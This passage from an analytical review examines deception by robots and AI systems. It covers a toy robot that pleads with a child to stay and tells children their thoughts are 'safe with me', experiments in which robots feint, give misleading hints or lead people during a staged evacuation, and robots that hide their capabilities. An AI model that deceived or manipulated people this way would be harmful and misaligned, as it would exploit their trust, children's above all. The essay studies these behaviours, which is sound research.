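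In Danaher's terms, this is superficial-state deception, and it combines words with movement as the Minecraft agents do. The toy also rewards daily use with "gems" and suggests content that requires a paid subscription, so the company gains if the deception makes children stay longer. But Murray and colleagues present only a sample of replies, and some were milder, such as an offer to come along. It is unclear which language model the toy uses, or whether that model or a fixed rule produced the scared face. The researchers also did not test whether children believed the toy. The adults who exercised with Pepper mostly took it for granted that a robot has no feelings, but a five-year-old may not.

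Miko 3 may also mislead children about privacy. Gadget Review's *AI Toys Are Teaching Kids About Sex and Chinese Politics* quotes it telling them, "your thoughts and feelings are safe with me". US Senator Blackburn's office wrote to the company about a privacy policy that lets the company keep biometric data for up to three years after a child last uses the product. The National (2025) reports that, according to a disclaimer, the company may share some data with game developers and advertisers.

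The quotation is secondhand, and biometric data are not the same as a child's secrets. But if the robot did say this, a child could reasonably conclude that nothing they told it would be shared, which the company does not promise. No one had to plan this false assurance, because a language model can produce a comforting sentence that suits the conversation without any information about what the company does with the recordings. On Sætra's view, the company would still be responsible, because it chose to put such a model in a toy.

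## What a physical body changes

Miko 3 put its hands to its face while pleading with a child to stay, adding a physical gesture to a plea that a chatbot could have typed. To test whether a body makes deception more effective, researchers have to compare the same deception with and without one. The main review of experiments on deceptive robots includes few such comparisons, and none isolates the effect of a body.

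Esposito and colleagues searched two databases for experiments in which a robot deliberately deceived the people whose reactions the researchers measured. From 439 records they kept 16 studies, published between 2010 and 2023, with 2,663 participants. The studies measured outcomes as different as tokens in a trust game and repetitions of an exercise, so the reviewers listed which measures rose and which fell rather than combining the results into an average effect through meta-analysis.

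Trust usually fell when a robot gave a false warning, recommended the wrong card, blamed its partner or moved deceptively. But people tended to find robots that cheated or feinted more engaging, and were more likely to think they had intentions. Robots that claimed to have feelings or tastes gained credibility and got people to exercise more. Esposito and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as low to moderate. One online study supplied 59% of the participants in their review. The review's participant total also omits 171 people from two experiments by Dragan and colleagues, although its tables include those experiments.

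The reviewers excluded disembodied systems such as chatbots because they think a robot's body affects how people perceive its deceptions in a distinctive way. They may be right, but a review that leaves those systems out cannot show it. Even in the studies it included, at least 2,087 of the 2,663 participants (78%) never met a physical robot. They took part online, watched videos or watched a simulated robot on a screen.

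### Robots compared with screens and voices

Bainbridge, Hart and Kim (2011), in *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents*, had people move books with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on live video. People cooperated readily with both. They were more likely to comply with an unusual request, to put books in the rubbish, when the robot was in the room.

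The robot and its requests were the same in both conditions, so the result is good evidence that physical presence increases compliance. It is weaker evidence about deception, because people can comply without believing anything false. Someone might, for example, throw away a book because refusing face to face feels awkward.

Li's survey of 33 experiments, *The benefit of being physically present* (2015), found that robots in the same room as people were more persuasive, and were seen more positively, than the same robots on video or virtual characters on a screen. Physical presence mattered more than whether people interacted with a robot or an animated character. Li compared the direction of the effects but did not calculate their average size.

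*The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains* reports that people learned more when a robot tutor was in the room than when they saw it on video or only heard its voice. The 100 participants solved puzzles. Three groups got personalised advice from the robot, each in one of these forms, while two other groups got random advice or none. The personalised advice was honest, so the study does not show whether a false hint would also have more effect if it came from a robot in the room.

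A physical robot does not always have the advantage. Powers, Kiesler and colleagues (2007), in *Comparing a Computer Agent with a Humanoid Robot*, found that people remembered less of a conversation about health when they had it with a real robot than with an agent on a screen, possibly because the robot's novelty distracted them. Distraction might keep people from noticing that a robot has contradicted itself, but it might also make them forget a false claim the robot made.

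The most direct evidence on misleading information comes from *Perceptions of Agent Loyalty with Ancillary Users* (Reig, Carter and colleagues, 2021), in which 48 people played spies searching an office for seven symbols that encoded a password, while avoiding seven decoys. The absent owner's artificial assistant gave them hints. For half the players, five hints led to symbols and two to decoys, and for the other half the numbers were reversed.

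The assistant took one of three forms: a small tabletop robot with a tablet for a head, the same tablet on a fixed stand, or a voice from a pair of speakers. A hidden experimenter controlled the voice, which was the same in all three. The robot turned its head towards the place each hint referred to, including the places with decoys.

Players who got mostly misleading hints agreed more strongly that the assistant had betrayed them (4.71 against 3.29 on a seven-point scale). The assistant's form (robot, tablet or voice) had no significant effect on trust, loyalty or betrayal. But players rated the voice higher than the robot for having made mistakes (5.31 against 3.44). Similarly, among players who got mostly misleading hints, six with the robot and six with the tablet wrote that the assistant was trying to hinder them, compared with one who heard the voice.

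People therefore seem to have given the voice more benefit of the doubt, which helps a deceiver without a body. Reig and colleagues suspect that people thought the voice knew less about the room because nothing about a pair of speakers suggests that it can see. Some of their data count against this. Several players guessed that the assistant knew where the tags were but not which were decoys, and these players were spread evenly across the three forms. Head movements cannot be the whole explanation either, because the tablet did not turn its head. Its animated eyes may have been enough to make bad advice look deliberate.

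Each combination of form and hints had only eight players, so these patterns need to be replicated. With 16 people per form, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more. The players spent most of their time looking for tags rather than at the assistant, which could have weakened any effect of its body.

### Following a robot that had already failed

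People can rely on a robot too much without anyone lying to them about what it can do. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" lead volunteers to a meeting room while a hidden researcher controlled it. The robot performed poorly on the way for half of the 26 people in the main experiment. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, its mistakes included leading people into the wrong room and driving in circles.

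The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through. All 26 followed it, including 13 who had just watched it fail. Because that group was so small, the result is compatible with a true rate of following a robot after seeing it fail as low as 75%.

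The researchers also ran smaller tests in which the robot failed in other ways. In some, an experimenter told people that the robot had broken down. In others, the robot directed them to a dark room blocked by furniture. Robinette told R&D World that of the 42 volunteers in all the tests, 37 followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit.

The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. The volunteers may also have assumed that a university would not let its robot lead them into danger. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner acknowledges that it is hard to stage a convincing emergency for people who know they are in an experiment.

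The label may have contributed too. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers' concern that people "seem willing to believe in the stated purpose of the robot" even after it has failed. This misplaced reliance comes close to deception. If a manufacturer sold more robots by printing "Emergency Guide Robot" on a machine that guided people badly, the label would be a false communication that benefits the manufacturer.

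Earlier research on virtual robots had suggested that people would be less forgiving. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), online participants had to find their way out of a virtual maze twice, choosing each time whether to use a robot guide. When the robot guided them badly, their self-reported trust fell by 53%, and trust strongly predicted whether people used the robot.

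The two experiments do not establish that people forgive a physical robot more easily than a virtual one, because they also had different participants and only one had real smoke and a real alarm. In the maze, people had to decide in advance whether they wanted a guide, whereas in the hallway the robot was already pointing the way. A mistake does not always stop people from following a virtual robot, either. In a different virtual evacuation that Wagner describes, 75% of people followed a robot that had made no mistakes and 60% followed one that had.

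*Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) repeated the physical test with 112 people who did not expect the alarm. About 95% followed the robot to a distant, less familiar exit, which makes it less likely that the first result was due to chance in a small sample. However, the study compared ways for robots to guide people, and neither it nor the 2016 experiment tested whether a lit arrow or a loudspeaker would have worked as well.

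Some comparisons of lies and false feedback also fail to isolate the effect of a physical body. Rogers's thesis on robots that lie for people's benefit examines the influence of an agent's presence, among other subjects. Compliance with the false police warning was higher in person than online, but the in-person participants averaged 19 years old and the online participants 36, so the difference can't be attributed to presence alone. Shim and Arkin's participants preferred a robot's feedback to a monitor's, but the monitor had no face, limbs or gestures.

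| Comparison | Besides physical presence, what differed? |
|---|---|
| Robot in the room or on live video (Bainbridge and colleagues) | Very little |
| Robot tutor, its video or its voice | Very little between robot and video; the voice also had no picture |
| Robot, tablet or voice (Reig and colleagues) | Head movements; the voice also had no face |
| Humanoid or coloured monitor (Shim and Arkin) | Humanlike appearance and gestures |
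| False police warning in person or online | Age and other characteristics of the participants, and the setting |
| Evacuation in a building or a virtual maze | Participants, smoke, alarm and the way people chose |

Except for a small study by Reig and colleagues, the comparisons that best isolate the effect of physical presence used honest robots. They make it plausible, but do not establish, that a robot can more easily get people to act on a falsehood when it is in the room. "Embodiment" also covers several different things, and not all of them make deception easier.

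### Movement and the traces it leaves

A robot's movements give people information before it finishes acting, so an arm can mislead them partway through a reach without making a statement they could later call a lie. But the arm eventually has to turn towards its actual target, which may reveal the deception in time for them to react.

A robot that misleads people by moving in one direction may later have to turn toward its real goal, which can expose the deception. Someone who writes a false text message can send it complete and never do anything that contradicts it. Speech is closer to movement, because a listener can react to a hesitation or a change of tone before the speaker has finished.

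However, people can respond to a robot's movement even when the robot is not physically present. Most of the people who judged Dragan and colleagues' deceptive paths saw them on a screen. In Wagner's virtual evacuation, 75% of people followed a robot that led them to the exit, but only 27% followed directions from robots posted along the route. Both kinds were virtual, so the difference must have come from how they guided people.

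Some movements also leave traces that can deceive people after the robot has gone. A fallen marker that points the wrong way can mislead a second searcher as easily as the first. But a robot's body also leaves unintended traces. If a heavy robot crosses a muddy yard to a decoy shed and then drives to the real store, it leaves tracks to both, and an investigator may be able to tell which set is newer.

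A chat log also lasts, and it records what someone said better than a physical trace does. But it may show nothing about what the system did elsewhere, and an investigator would need other records for that, such as a server's logs. Speech leaves no trace unless someone records it. Physical traces are limited as evidence mainly because they are ambiguous. A careless passer-by could also have knocked over the marker.

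### Sensors, motors and mistakes

Someone deceiving through text usually knows exactly what the target will receive, but someone deceiving through a robot has to consider what the target can see, hear and otherwise detect. For example, a guard robot might turn off its lights and stand still so that intruders will think it has no power. This may fool an intruder with ordinary eyesight, but one with a thermal camera can see that the robot's motors are warm.

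Extra senses help the target of a deception only if it compares the information from them, which Wagner and Arkin's simulated seekers did not do. Inattention both helps and hurts the target, because someone who is looking away will miss a false gesture but also the action it was meant to hide.

The deceiver's own senses matter too. The Minecraft imposters killed nobody when they saw the game from a first-person view. Text has a minor equivalent of a mismatch between senses, since white letters on a white page are invisible to a human reader but not to a program that extracts the text.

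A robot also has to produce its false signal with real motors, as the hide-and-seek robot did when it missed its markers, whereas a false sentence on a screen normally arrives exactly as the sender wrote it. Faces are no easier to control. In an experiment by Endrass and colleagues (2014), which Esposito and colleagues review, 96 people rated a robot's lopsided smiles as less happy than symmetrical ones, whatever the eyes were doing. A robot with one weak motor at the corner of its mouth could therefore look insincere by accident.

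Imperfect movement usually helps the person a robot is trying to deceive, but it can also make deception look like clumsiness. Some of the people who faced Dragan and colleagues' robot arm attributed its deceptive reach to the way it was built. Deception by a voice assistant can similarly pass for mishearing, and deception by a chatbot for misunderstanding. These explanations become less convincing each time the "mistake" benefits the machine, and as people come to expect better hardware.

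### Hidden abilities

People judge a body's abilities by its appearance and by what they have seen it do. That is why Terada and Ito's robot could hide how fast it could move, and why a robot that turned its eyes away could keep filming unnoticed.

Using hidden speed or strength reveals it, so the advantage is temporary, but a hidden camera can work for years undetected. Software can also hide its abilities. For example, a voice assistant can record when people think it is off. A chatbot without access to a camera or microphone learns mainly what people choose to type, while a cleaning robot can record how people behave when they are not interacting with it.

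People can inspect a robot's body for signs of deception, whereas chatbot users cannot inspect the company's servers. A suspicious householder can look for lenses, tape over them or shut the robot in a cupboard. But inspecting the body reveals only the hardware, so the householder might find a camera without learning where the pictures go or how long the company keeps them.

### Physical danger

False text can lead to a death, but only if someone acts on it, such as a patient who takes the wrong dose of a medicine. A robot can also injure the person it deceives directly, because they share the same space. If an industrial arm feints to the left and a worker steps into the space on its right, the arm can hit the worker when it swings back.

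Danger can help a robot deceive people. People in a smoky hallway have little time to check a robot's directions, and an opponent who fears injury has more reason to retreat from a robot that only seems strong. But danger also makes people careful. Participants in Bainbridge and colleagues' study gave the robot more personal space when it was in the room than when it was on video, and that caution would protect them from some feints.

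A loudspeaker could also send people towards a fire, so only some of this risk is specific to robots. In *Overtrust in the Robotic Age*, Wagner, Borenstein and Howard (2018) discuss how people might endanger themselves by relying on a machine, both in self-driving cars and in emergencies. Wagner proposes as a rule that having no evacuation robot is better than having one that may increase the risk.

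Experiments provide little evidence of how people would respond to a deceptive robot that could hurt them, since researchers cannot ethically create that danger. A volunteer who follows a robot through artificial smoke may behave differently in a burning building.

### Bystanders

When a robot deals with someone in a shared room, other people are usually watching. This can help the person being deceived, because a colleague who sees the robot hide a tool can tell them. A private chat has no such witness unless someone shares a screenshot. A chatbot can also give two people in the same office contradictory answers without either noticing, but when a robot points left, everyone who can see it sees the same gesture.

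Because anyone nearby can see what a robot does, one false signal can mislead many people at once. A guard robot that visits an empty shed can fool everyone watching it. A false announcement over a loudspeaker or a false post on a public website can also mislead many people at once.

A robot may also deceive bystanders on its owner's behalf. In Reig and colleagues' study, 42 of the 48 players thought the assistant belonged to the person who worked in the office. Those who got mostly misleading hints agreed more strongly that it was loyal to someone else (4.50 against 3.17), whatever form the assistant took. A visitor to a house with a robot is in a similar position, because they did not choose the robot, may not know what it records and cannot change its settings.

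Just seeing other people go a different way can make someone less likely to follow a robot. In Wagner's virtual evacuation, the share of people who followed a robot with no previous mistakes fell from 75% to 45% when they saw a crowd running the other way. If the robot had also made a mistake earlier, fewer than 12% followed it. This tendency protects people when the robot is wrong, but when the crowd is wrong, it draws them away from a robot that is leading them to the safe exit.
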